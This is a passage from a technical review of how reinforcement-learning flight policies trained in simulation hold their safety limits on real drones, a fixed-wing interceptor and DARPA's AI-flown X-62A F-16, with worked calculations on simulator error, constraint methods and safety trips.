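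Training has the same weakness when it optimizes an average over randomly varied drones. A policy can get a higher average reward by flying faster on most of them, even if it crashes on a few unusual ones. Limits on average constraint violations also allow this. Some methods formally bound how much violations can increase from simulator to aircraft, but the racing policies had no such bound.

Two hardware faults show how this happened on the race drone. In the first, hard maneuvers and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, making its readings unreliable. The software used those readings to estimate the drone's position, so the estimate quickly became wrong and the drone crashed. This caused both of M17's failures. Randomizing drag or motor strength can't prepare a policy for this fault because no choice of those parameters produces a false position estimate.

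To solve this, the team changed the software to compare each reading with the acceleration that the drone model predicted, and to use the prediction if the two differed by more than 22 m/s². M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Seven flights is a small sample, but the recorded data from the earlier crashes also showed that the corrected software would have tracked the drone accurately.

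The second fault was in the camera, whose long cables bent under high thrust and touched other electronics. The interference corrupted 8% to 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. On one, the drone flew more than 25 meters without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

Both faults were more likely during aggressive maneuvers. The simulator rewarded speed but did not include the risk of these faults, so faster policies could look better in training while becoming less safe on the real drone.

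### Estimating the drone's condition in flight

Randomization produces one policy that has to suit every drone in the range. SkyDreamer instead estimates the physical parameters of the drone it is flying and adjusts accordingly. Its network receives gate outlines from the camera, along with rotation rates and rotor speeds. During training, it also learned to reconstruct the drone's position, speed and physical parameters, using true values from the simulator. On the real drone, it estimates them from its sensors alone.

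This is still a fixed policy. The network's memory changes during flight, but its weights stay the same, unlike those of the drones that Pan and colleagues retrained in the air.

In simulation, many of the estimates settled within about a second, before the drone reached the first gate. The network estimated maximum rotor speed and rotor thrust well, but it could not estimate drag. Some estimates drifted on longer flights.

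The rotor-speed estimate helped when a battery ran down during a real flight. The maximum rotor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the lowest value used in training, 2,480. Because thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed, the drone lost more than half its maximum thrust. The network tracked the change and altered the drone's path, and the drone finished all five laps.

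That was only one flight, and other evidence is less encouraging. Ferede and colleagues gave their simpler policies extra information in simulation, such as recent commands or the drone's true parameters, and found no clear improvement. They suggest that longer training or different settings might change this.

On three small tracks, SkyDreamer completed 15 of 15 flights, or 75 laps. The count excludes one flight that Verraest and colleagues aborted because the software didn't register that the drone had passed a gate. Fifteen successes in 15 flights are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

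On a larger track, where it reached 21 m/s, it completed five of six flights. The sixth ended in a crash, on a drone whose camera was mounted at an angle outside the training range. On three of the five completed flights, the drone audibly touched a gate once or twice. Those three flights count as successes because they finished the course, but they would violate a constraint that forbids contact.

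### A fixed-wing interceptor

Fixed-wing aircraft also risk stalling. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko trained a policy to steer a 2.9-kilogram airplane toward another aircraft using a camera in its nose. The policy controls the throttle and control surfaces directly, without a conventional autopilot.

The researchers measured the airplane on three flights, two of them with a vane that recorded its angle of attack. The model fitted lift fairly well but sideways force very poorly, and one of the sideways-force coefficients changed sign between flights. The researchers judged the model good enough because training would randomize the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%.

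Stall was one of their main problems. The simulator calculates the lift coefficient as

C_L = 0.31 + 2.90α + 0.50δ,

where α is the angle of attack in radians and δ is the elevator command. This is a straight line, so with a neutral elevator the simulated wing produces about twice as much lift at 60° as at 25°. A real wing would have stalled. Without some restriction, a policy could learn to turn using lift that does not exist.

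The researchers trained the policy to avoid stall instead of modeling it. At first they ended each simulated flight when the angle of attack passed 25°, near the largest angle they had measured. Many flights ended this way, but the policy didn't learn to avoid the limit. They then added a penalty that starts at 10° and rises steeply. By 25° it outweighs the largest reward the policy can earn for closing in on its target. In a simulated flight they examined in detail, the angle stayed within 10°. They give no angle-of-attack measurements for the real interceptions, so it is unclear how well the policy kept to the limit there.

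Timing also caused problems on the real airplane. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second, but the onboard software at first supplied only 10 to 20, and matching the rates was important to making the policy work. An earlier policy had received the time since the engagement began as an input. In the simulator this never exceeded the length of a flight, but on the airplane the program ran continuously, so the number grew far beyond anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed that input.

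They tested the policy in three steps. The first two used virtual targets that software added to the camera data, which removed the danger of a collision:

- **Stationary virtual target:** the airplane reached it on five of six attempts.
- **Moving virtual target:** it came within 3 meters on four of eight attempts. It missed by more on two, and the researchers aborted the other two because it steered away.
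- **Real aircraft:** three of six attempts succeeded. Human pilots took over at close range to prevent a collision, so the researchers estimated the distances from video, at roughly 3 to 8 meters.

The two aborted attempts probably began with bad estimates of the target's position, which took the policy outside the conditions it had trained for.

### The simulator error

After the real flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found that a mistake in the simulator had made turning about twice as hard as it really is.

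The mistake came from mixing two frames of reference. Engineers can describe an aircraft's velocity relative to the ground or relative to the aircraft itself. If F is the total force, m the mass, v the velocity and ω the rate of rotation, the equations are

ground frame: acceleration = F/m

aircraft frame: acceleration = F/m − ω × v.

The extra term accounts for the rotation of the aircraft frame. In a steady turn, the airplane always moves in the direction of its nose, so its velocity in its own frame is constant. The simulator tracked motion in the ground frame but still included the extra term, which acted like a real force opposing the turn.

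Suppose the airplane flies at 25 m/s and its wings produce 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration. In reality, it turns at 10/25 = 0.4 radians per second, in a circle with a radius of 62.5 meters. In the faulty simulator, part of the force has to cancel the extra term. The equation for a steady turn becomes

ωv = F/m − ωv, so F/m = 2ωv.

The same wings now turn the airplane at only 0.2 radians per second, and the radius doubles to 125 meters.

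The factor-of-two error is much larger than the 30% randomization, yet the policy still worked on the real airplane. It performed only slightly worse in the corrected simulator than in the faulty one. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy is robust, but the direction of the error probably helped too.

The real airplane could make every turn that the policy had learned, and with less force. Less force means a smaller angle of attack, so the airplane stayed further from a stall. If the airplane turned faster than expected, the policy could use its next measurements to command a gentler turn, since it sent new commands about 50 times a second.

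An error in the other direction would have been more dangerous. If the simulated airplane could turn in 62.5 meters but the real one needed 125, the policy might not start turning until it was 70 meters from a boundary, and no correction could then keep the real airplane inside. The policy would probably also command more elevator when the turn came out too wide, raising the angle of attack toward a stall.

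The results of Ferede and colleagues fit this explanation. Their real drones flew slower on average than the simulated ones in every test, so the simulator overestimated speed, and the policies with no randomization failed. This does not prove that the overestimate caused the failures, because the simulator may have had other errors.

Designers can also deliberately make a simulator harder than reality. The MonoRace policies trained on gates with openings of 0.40 to 0.55 meters, while the real openings were 1.5 meters wide. The policy trained on the narrowest gates was the slowest and the most reliable.

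Pessimistic errors can still cause trouble, because an airplane that responds more strongly than expected may overcorrect and start to oscillate. The interceptor yawed back and forth in flight, although the researchers think the simulator error is an unlikely cause.

A single modeling error can also make a simulator underestimate one limit and overestimate another. Too much simulated drag makes a racing drone slower, which looks cautious, but it also teaches the policy that the drone loses speed quickly before a sharp turn. The real drone then arrives too fast and may hit the gate.

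## Obstacle limits learned in simulation and tested on a real quadrotor

Racing policies learn to avoid hitting gates through rewards and penalties, without an explicit limit on how much contact is acceptable. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) set an explicit limit on how close a quadrotor could come to obstacles. They trained the policy in one simulator, then measured how far it crossed into obstacles in that simulator, in a second simulator and on a real drone.

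The drone has to fly to a target at up to 1 m/s in a room with four vertical cylinders. The policy receives the drone's state and the exact position and radius of every cylinder, so it doesn't have to detect them. It commands total thrust and rotation rates. The training simulator is differentiable, like the one Pan and colleagues used.

### How the limit enters training

Training has to

minimize J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ α,

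where θ stands for the policy's weights, J is the task cost (for flying at the wrong velocity or jerkily), C is an obstacle score and α is its limit, 0.35. The software calculates C in three steps:

1. At each time step, it converts the clearance s, the distance in meters from the drone's center to the nearest cylinder's surface, into a cost. Outside the cylinder the cost is roughly e^(−4s), or 0.37 at 25 cm. It is 0.97 at the surface and rises toward a cap of 2 inside.
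2. It combines the costs c_t of one flight into a score, (1/20) · ln(average of e^(20·c_t)).
3. It combines the scores of 256 simulated flights with the same formula, using 5 in place of 20.

This formula, called log-mean-exp, gives a value between the average and the maximum. Suppose a drone touches a cylinder's surface for 10 of 300 steps and stays far away otherwise. Its average cost is 0.03, but its log-mean-exp score is 0.80. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the score ranked a colliding flight above a clean one 99.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the flight's total cost.

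The policy then trains to minimize J + λ(C − α). After each update, the software also adjusts the penalty weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.05 · (C − α)).

Capping the cost let this weight, λ, settle at 2.29. Without the cap, λ kept growing because deep collisions raised it by large amounts and safe flights barely lowered it.

A policy can meet this limit and still hit obstacles. If 254 of the 256 flights score 0.3 and two score 0.8, the combined score is 0.32, below the 0.35 limit, even though two drones touch a cylinder. In 10,240 new simulated flights, the trained policy reached every target but entered a cylinder on 0.44% of flights.

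### Two simulators and a real drone

In the training simulator, the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate within one 0.03-second step. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, models the flight in more detail. In the Gazebo tests, the policy's commands went through PX4, the flight-control software that also ran on the real drone. Tan and colleagues did not change the policy between tests. A motion-capture system supplied the real drone's position.

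| Test | Flights | Velocity-tracking cost | Obstacle score | Incursions into obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 100 | 0.068 | 0.669 | 0.1 mm deep on average |
| Gazebo | 100 | 0.077 | 0.863 | 18.8 mm deep on average, 97.1 mm at worst |
| Real drone, a tenth of the same cases | 10 | 0.096 | 0.836 | None |
| Real drone, continuous circuit | 12 legs | Not reported | Not reported | One leg, up to 8 cm deep |

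The training simulator's figures are consistent with a single flight entering an obstacle by about 12 mm. In Gazebo, at least 20 of the 100 flights must have entered an obstacle, because the average depth over all flights was 18.8 mm and no flight exceeded 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues think the likely causes are noise and differences in how the low-level controller responds.

All ten real flights were clean, which suggests the real drone did somewhat better than the Gazebo one. At an incursion rate of 20%, ten flights would all be clean only about 11% of the time. But ten clean flights are also consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

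A real flight with the average score of 0.836 must have brought the drone's center within about 4 cm of an obstacle's surface. An incursion counts only when the center of mass crosses that surface, so part of the drone's body could already have been inside. Nothing broke because the policy was avoiding virtual cylinders, and the physical obstacles only approximated their shape.

In the harder circuit test, the drone flew between 12 waypoints on a ring around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m, compared with at least 1.4 m in training. It reached all 12 waypoints and stayed clear of the obstacles on 11 legs, with an 8 cm intrusion on the other. That intrusion is within the range seen in Gazebo, so in this case the second simulator was a better guide to the risk than the first.

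### Why limits fail before performance does

The tracking cost rose by 13% from the training simulator to Gazebo, while the average incursion became almost 200 times deeper. Optimization makes this kind of result likely because a shorter path usually earns more reward, so training moves the path toward the obstacle until it reaches the limit. Suppose the best path passes 2 cm from a cylinder and the real drone drifts 5 cm toward the cylinder. The drift hardly affects the reward on a 6-meter flight, but it puts the drone 3 cm inside the cylinder.

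Training also tends to select maneuvers whose risk the simulator underestimates. If two maneuvers are equally dangerous in reality, a policy under a safety limit will make more use of the one that looks safer in the simulator.

In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) traced a real collision to such a mismatch. Their Crazyflie policies learned by copying an expert controller in simulation, not by reinforcement learning. A drone running one of these policies hit an obstacle in the real room. When they started the simulator from the drone's state just before the crash, the same policy avoided the obstacle.

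That policy avoided collisions on 41% of simulated flights and 3 of 12 real ones. The drop could be chance, since a policy with a 41% success rate would succeed on 3 or fewer of 12 flights about one time in five. Qiu and colleagues trained another policy on demonstrations in which software deliberately pushed the expert toward obstacles, so the recordings included recoveries. It succeeded on 73% of simulated flights and 9 of 12 real ones.

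### How far the real cost can differ

A standard result limits how much a policy's cost can change between a simulator and reality. It measures the simulator's error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any event at the next step. If this is at most ε in every state, and flights start in the same way in both, then

|J_c(π, f_real) − J_c(π, f_sim)| ≤ γ · c_max · ε / (1 − γ)²,

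where c_max is the highest cost of one step and γ is the discount factor. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version that also allows for different starting states.

The formula follows from a worst case. At each step, the real drone has at most an ε chance of going somewhere the simulated one would not. It could then incur the maximum cost at every later step, for a total of γ · c_max/(1 − γ), discounted to the time of the error. Summing this over all steps, with later steps discounted, gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

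With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the highest possible cost is 100. An error of ε = 0.001 allows a difference of 9.9, while ε = 0.01 allows a difference of 99, which barely limits what the real cost could be.

Simulated and real costs can differ greatly. Suppose a simulator leaves out a fault that has a 0.1% chance of occurring at each step and puts the drone permanently outside its limits. A policy with no other violations has a simulated cost of 0 and a real cost of 9.0. If the fault has a 1% chance per step, the real cost is about 50.

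Total variation is also a very strict measure for a drone. If random disturbances typically move the drone by 1 mm per step, ε = 0.001 requires the simulator's average prediction to be accurate to about 0.0025 mm, which no drone simulator achieves. Real policies often do much better than this worst-case bound because they measure the drone's position again at the next step and correct small errors, which the bound ignores.

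### Margins and their price

One remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the cost can rise by at most g from simulation to reality, a simulated limit of d − g keeps the real cost within its limit d. The bound rarely gives a usable g. With d = 5 and ε = 0.001, g is 9.9, so the simulated limit would be 5 − 9.9 = −4.9, and no policy can have a negative cost. Engineers therefore have to choose margins from measured errors.

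The equivalent for obstacles is to make them larger in the simulator. Tan and colleagues suggest basing the increase on the incursions in Gazebo. An increase of 10 cm would have covered the worst of those, as well as the real drone's 8 cm incursion. Because the policy receives each cylinder's radius as an input, engineers can also enlarge the obstacles after training by giving it larger radii. Tan and colleagues do not report testing either approach.

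Safety margins reduce the space a drone can fly through. Suppose a drone is 30 cm wide. Its center must stay at least 15 cm from an obstacle to keep its body clear, and a 10 cm allowance for model error raises that to 25 cm. With 25 cm lost on each side, a 1.01 m gap leaves 0.51 m for the drone's center, and a 0.5 m gap leaves no room.

The comparison by Tan and colleagues shows the same conflict between safety and usefulness. Each method flew the same 10,240 simulated routes. The clearance column gives the distance that 95% of flights kept from the obstacles, and a negative number means the drone's center went inside an obstacle.

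| Method | Reached target | Entered an obstacle | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 100% | 0.44% | 0.018 m |
| B2N, a fixed penalty with a different cost formula | 100% | 0% | 0.665 m |
| Fixed penalty weight of 4 | 100% | 99.2% | −0.662 m |
| Fixed penalty weight of 16 | 67.9% | 8.7% | −0.044 m |
| Fixed penalty weight of 32 | 19.4% | 0.3% | 0.081 m |
| CGPO, total cost limit of 40 | 97.7% | 92.8% | −0.664 m |
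| CGPO, total cost limit of 5 | 10.3% | 4.1% | 0.042 m |

CGPO limits the total cost of a flight. Lowering that limit from 40 to 5 prevented most collisions but also kept the drone from reaching most targets. B2N had no collisions and kept a margin that would easily have covered a 10 cm model error, but its task cost was 45% higher than that of Tan and colleagues' policy.

That margin helped less in a tighter space. With eight cylinders and gaps as small as 0.5 m, B2N reached its target on only 58.3% of flights, compared with 99.0% for Tan and colleagues' policy. Neither policy was safe, since on the worst 5% of flights B2N went at least 38 cm into an obstacle and the other policy at least 19 cm.

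### Testing a policy before it flies

A fixed margin is the same everywhere, although a simulator may be accurate in some conditions and poor in others. SPiDR, a method from 2025, adds a larger margin where the simulator is less certain. As Tangri and Calliess describe it, SPiDR trains the policy on several versions of the simulator with different physical parameters. It adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions disagree:

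training cost = ordinary cost + weight × disagreement.

The policy learns to avoid those states or pass through them less often. The guarantee depends on the range of simulators, so it does not cover effects that all of them omit.

Tangri and Calliess propose Dejavu, which instead tests each new policy before it controls the real system. Meanwhile, a known safe policy keeps operating and supplies recordings. Dejavu uses importance sampling on these recordings to estimate the cost the new policy would have incurred. If the safe policy had a 50% chance of choosing the recorded command and the new policy has a 60% chance, the weight for that step is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Dejavu multiplies these weights along the recording and applies them to the costs. On average, the weighted cost equals the new policy's real cost.

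The new policy takes over only if a statistical upper bound on its cost is below the limit. Engineers can check the bound after every batch of recordings without weakening the guarantee. Dejavu divides a total error probability among the tests so that the guarantee covers an unlimited series of new policies. In the simplest division, the first test gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on, in a series that adds up to 1. In the experiments, the total was 7.5% and the starting policy had a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, so the proven chance of ever using an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

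This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality, but a poor simulator produces worse policies, which need more recordings to pass or never pass.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with SPiDR and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which here learned directly in the target environment. The three tasks were running under a speed limit, steering a point around hazards and crossing an icy grid. All the "real" environments were simulators too, with altered masses, motor strengths or slipperiness, so the comparison involved no hardware. Over 20 training runs per task:

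- **Dejavu** stayed within its permitted rate of unsafe policies on every task and earned more reward than the other safe methods.
- **SPiDR** also stayed safe but earned less reward.
- **CPO** earned the most reward but often used policies that exceeded the cost limit.

SPiDR used no data from the target environment during these runs, but Tangri and Calliess had chosen its penalty weight by trying four or five values in that environment. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it used as many as 10 million recorded steps on the two larger tasks. A drone receiving 50 commands per second would have to fly for 56 hours to record that many.

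One assumption behind Dejavu's guarantee held only approximately. The software caps the weights at about 2.7 because they can grow very large over a long recording, but the proof assumes that they never reach the cap. On the running task, capping removed an average of 20% of the total weight, which lowers the estimate of a policy's cost. If this loss were the same at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times that task's cost limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the early steps count most and lose the least weight. In separate simulated runs of the same three tasks, the policies also stayed within the permitted failure rate.

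Applying Dejavu to aircraft would raise further problems because it limits only average cost and assumes that the real dynamics stay constant, even though batteries age and weather changes.

### Limiting each training update

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did test a policy on a real drone. Their method works like a safety filter, but it corrects changes to the policy during training instead of commands in flight. Let V be the policy's constraint cost minus its limit, so that V ≤ 0 is safe. Each proposed change ξ to the policy's weights has to satisfy

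αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

The middle term is the predicted change in V, and the last term makes the condition stricter for large policy changes. The drone experiment used α = 0.1. With that value, when V = −0.1, a policy change can raise the predicted V by at most 0.01. When V = +0.1, it must lower the predicted V by at least 0.01. If the policy change that PPO proposes doesn't meet the condition, the software uses the nearest one that does.

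Mestres and colleagues proved that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a bound that depends on the errors in the estimates of V and its slope. Tightening the limit by that amount would remove the violations. This margin accounts for estimation errors during training but not for differences between the simulator and the real drone.

The Crazyflie had to hover at a target that moved every 5 seconds, among obstacles, some of which flew toward it. A violation meant that the drone's body came within 10 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the arena, a margin chosen so that a small error in real flight would not cause a collision. In simulation, the method kept violations low and earned about as much task reward as PPO with penalties, which violated the limit more often. Stronger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

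The cost function was designed to keep at least 95% of flights free of violations. It adds almost 1 for each unsafe step and subtracts a tiny amount for each safe one. The subtractions total 0.05 over 1,000 steps, so flights can average at most 0.05 unsafe steps, and no more than 5% of flights can contain one. This reasoning requires every step to count equally, but the experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, so the first step of a 10-second flight counted about 23,000 times as much as the last. With that discounting, the formal limit on the violation probability rises above 100%. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of their theory's assumptions and that its guarantees are loose.

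On the real drone, the policy avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena without further training. Mestres and colleagues do not report how many flights they made or how close the drone came to the obstacles, so the test shows that the policy can work but not how often it fails.

### Verifying a region of starting states

A policy may be safe from an ordinary hover but not from a steep tilt at high speed. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, therefore produce a policy together with a region of starting states from which it has passed a statistical test. The process is:

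1. Calculate a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, according to a linear model of the drone.
2. Train a neural network to fly safely from states in that region.
3. Simulate flights from random starting states. If any flight breaks a limit, add it to the training set and train again.
4. Once enough flights in a row are clean, enlarge the region and repeat.

Passing the test shows, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of flights from the region break a limit. If the number of flights is fixed in advance, this requires 459 flights without a violation, by the same reasoning as the rule of three but at a higher confidence level.

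The final region for a simulated quadrotor had 224 times the volume of the one for the linear controller. The region has 12 dimensions, one for each state variable, so it grew by an average of only 57% in each. Four policies trained with SAC or variants of it broke limits on 15% to 54% of simulated flights that started in the larger region. Training them took about 10 hours on a single desktop processor, compared with 14 hours on as many as 1,000 processor cores for the verified policy.

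Curcio and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a large fan. The linear controller failed with the fan on. Both neural policies completed the course, and the one trained with sensor and motor noise tracked it most accurately. The published results include tracking errors and completion times but not the rate of violations, so they do not test the 1% figure on the real drone. That figure applies only to simulated flights with the starting states and disturbances the researchers chose.

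Policies from the first stage had passed the same statistical test on the original small region, but in Gazebo, a different simulator, none of them completed the waypoint course and one crashed. The course may have taken the drone outside the region in which they had passed. Policies from the final stage completed the course, and Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for a real drone. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder flights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a larger region from that of more training.

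## Machine-learning agents in a modified F-16

Curcio and colleagues flew their quadrotor in an indoor cage, which would have limited the damage if the policy had failed. A crewed jet can't be confined this way, so the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their limits, relies on a safety pilot and an automatic system that takes control away from experimental software.

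In December 2022, policies from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, began flying the jet. The developers had trained these policies, which they call agents, in simulation, largely by reinforcement learning. In September 2023, ACE agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

### How the jet takes control back

VISTA first flew in 1992 as a jet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its experimental software runs alongside the original flight-control computer and does not replace it, according to Calspan, the company that helped to develop the jet. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes a typical test:

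1. The safety pilot, in the rear seat, flies the jet to the starting altitude and speed.
2. The person in the front seat loads an agent from a tablet.
3. The crew hands control to the agent by pressing a button.
4. If the jet breaks one of the preset limits, or if the pilot switches the agent off, the normal F-16 controls take over.

The Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the jet, calls the automatic part "safety trips". The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it began flying AI agents.

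Because recovery takes time, the experimental controls need tighter limits than the jet itself. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) gives these limits as −2.44 to +6.8 g, an angle of attack of 16° and a speed of 440 knots. An ordinary F-16 can pull about 9 g, so a safety trip at 6.8 g left some room to overshoot.

A trip is cruder than the safety filters on the small quadrotors because it ends the agent's control instead of correcting a single command. This has one advantage, which is that an agent can't complete its task by depending on the corrections. The disadvantage is that each trip also ends the test. Singletary and colleagues argue that abrupt trips are too restrictive for flying close to the limits. Their own software blends two commands:

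command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ is 0 when the jet is far from its limits and rises toward 1 as it gets closer. If the pilot commands 4 g, the backup maneuver needs 1 g and λ is 0.5, the jet receives a command of 2.5 g. A trip jumps straight from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

Engineers can use a safety filter and trips together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight test of a neural network with a safety filter, a set of trips and a safety pilot.

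### Violations in the simulator

ACE's agents trained in simulators, where they could break limits freely. In August 2020, one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The Washington Times (2024), citing a DARPA video, reported that the agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety*, Ryan Hefron, then ACE's program manager, said the early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before the live flights. The 5–0 score therefore doesn't show how well the agent would have done within a real jet's limits.

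Shield AI, one of the developers, describes its process in *Autonomy for the World* (2025). Its agents flew millions of simulated dogfights a day against a changing group of opponents. An agent had to pass tests in a detailed simulator and on real aircraft hardware before it could fly. In flight, it had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The pilots would stop the engagement if the agent broke either of these "knock-it-off" criteria.

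Shield AI also writes that "near-zero safety violations" were a top priority. This was a goal, not a measured result, so it does not contradict the Air Force's later statement that the agents broke no training rules. An agent with a near-zero violation rate could also break limits many times in simulation and never in flight. If it broke a limit in one of every 10,000 dogfights, it would do so about 100 times in a million simulated ones but would probably fly 20 real ones without a violation.

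### From the simulator to the jet

DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first. VISTA let the program skip that step and save at least a year, as Hefron explained in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Most small-drone projects limited the cost of early failures by using cheap aircraft. ACE went directly to an expensive aircraft with people on board, and relied on the safety trips and the pilot to stop a failure before it became a crash.

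EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew agents on the jet against simulated opponents in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested agents from a separate program in the same weeks and counts 12 flight tests for the two programs together. The manager of AFRL's program told Breaking Defense there were about eight flights for ACE and six for his own program, or 14 in total. The agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours, according to a company release in 50SkyShades' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy*.

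DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI also found that simulated and real flight did not match exactly. Neither says how large the differences were or which limits they affected, so the sim-to-real gap is documented in much less detail here than for the Delft racing drones.

Shield AI gives one example of unsafe behavior. On early flights, its agent approached the other aircraft too aggressively. The test pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance between the aircraft, and the engineers added this constraint to training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved on the next flights.

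As with the drone descending toward an altitude floor, a jet that approaches another faster needs more distance to slow down. To stay 1,000 feet from the other jet, a jet that can reduce its closing speed by 20 feet per second every second must begin slowing 2,000 feet away if it is closing at 200 feet per second, and 3,250 feet away if it is closing at 300 feet per second.

The tests also avoided the common problem of poor sensor data. Daigle (2024) reports that both jets in the dogfights carried equipment that measured their positions precisely, much as motion capture did for the indoor drones. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that VISTA had no real-world sensors and did not face uncooperative opponents. The flights were a better test of whether the agents could handle real aerodynamics than of whether they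 could cope with missing or misleading information.

### Retraining on the ground

Each agent flew as a fixed policy and did not learn in the air. Engineers used the flight data to prepare a new version on the ground. AFRL says its team could update an agent and fly the new version within hours. In the later ACE tests, engineers retrained agents daily and reprogrammed the jet overnight, according to The Washington Times. They sometimes loaded an agent after takeoff, but this replaced one fixed policy with another.

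Pan and colleagues' Zurich drones used a similar loop, but with a new policy every 5 seconds. The F-16's slower loop gives people time to examine each new version and test it in a simulator, so they have a chance to find out whether it is worse than the last before it flies.

Frequent software changes make the flight record harder to interpret. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A retrained agent is a new policy, so the safe flights of earlier versions are only indirect evidence of its safety.

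The jet was designed for quick changes. Thurling and Landers wrote in 2001 that engineers could change the experimental software and have the jet ready to fly in under an hour. They described the computers running this software as not critical to flight safety. The normal controls could always take over, so engineers did not have to prove every change safe in advance.

The ACE agents could respond to the jet's behavior at each moment, but their networks stayed the same throughout a flight. VISTA has also flown controllers that adapt in flight. In 1996, one estimated the jet's response in real time while the jet simulated the loss of one horizontal tail, and the jet still handled well enough for landing. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a more recent series of flights with an adaptive system called SAFE.

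### The dogfights of September 2023

The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place over a couple of weeks. The agents started with defensive maneuvers, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, twice Shield AI's minimum, at 1,200 miles per hour.

If that was their combined closing speed, two jets heading straight at each other from 2,000 feet would collide in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who saw the agent turn the wrong way at that distance would have almost no time to react. Practice dogfights are dangerous for human pilots too. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that F-16s and F/A-18s had had dozens of midair collisions in recent decades.

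Officials made three main statements about safety:

- **Training rules:** Valpiani said "there were no violations of the training rules", as The Debrief quotes him. These rules set out what pilots regard as safe and ethical conduct.
- **The pilot's switch during the dogfights:** Kohler writes that the safety pilots did not have to use it at any point.
- **Earlier flights:** Hefron said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

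The number of flights behind these statements is unclear. Kohler counts 21 flights in less than a year of work that ended with the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the dogfight results for national security reasons.

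The three statements don't cover automatic trips. A trip can disengage the agent before it breaks a training rule and without the pilot touching the switch, so all three statements could be true even if trips had disengaged the agents many times.

On a later flight, in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while agents maneuvered against a simulated threat. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test. A trip would have handed control to the pilot, so there was probably none.

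### What the safety record supports

If 21 flights were independent trials of one unchanging system, zero violations would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 13% per flight. Even that limit can't be inferred for a single agent from the ACE record, because the flights involved several developers' agents and many versions of the software.

It is better evidence about the agents, limits, trips and pilots working together. Suppose agent A would reach a limit on one flight in five and agent B on one flight in 1,000. On both, the trip fails to prevent a violation one time in 100, and the pilot then fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance of a violation on each flight is:

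agent A: 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or one flight in 5,000

agent B: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one flight in a million.

Agent A reaches a limit 200 times as often as agent B, but either would almost certainly complete 21 flights without a violation. The number of trips would distinguish them, much as the number of corrections did for the filtered quadrotor policies. A would trip about four times in those flights, while B would probably not trip at all.

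The failures may not be independent. In a close nose-to-nose pass, a late trip also leaves the pilot less time, so both protections are more likely to fail together. The real risk would then be higher than the multiplied figure.

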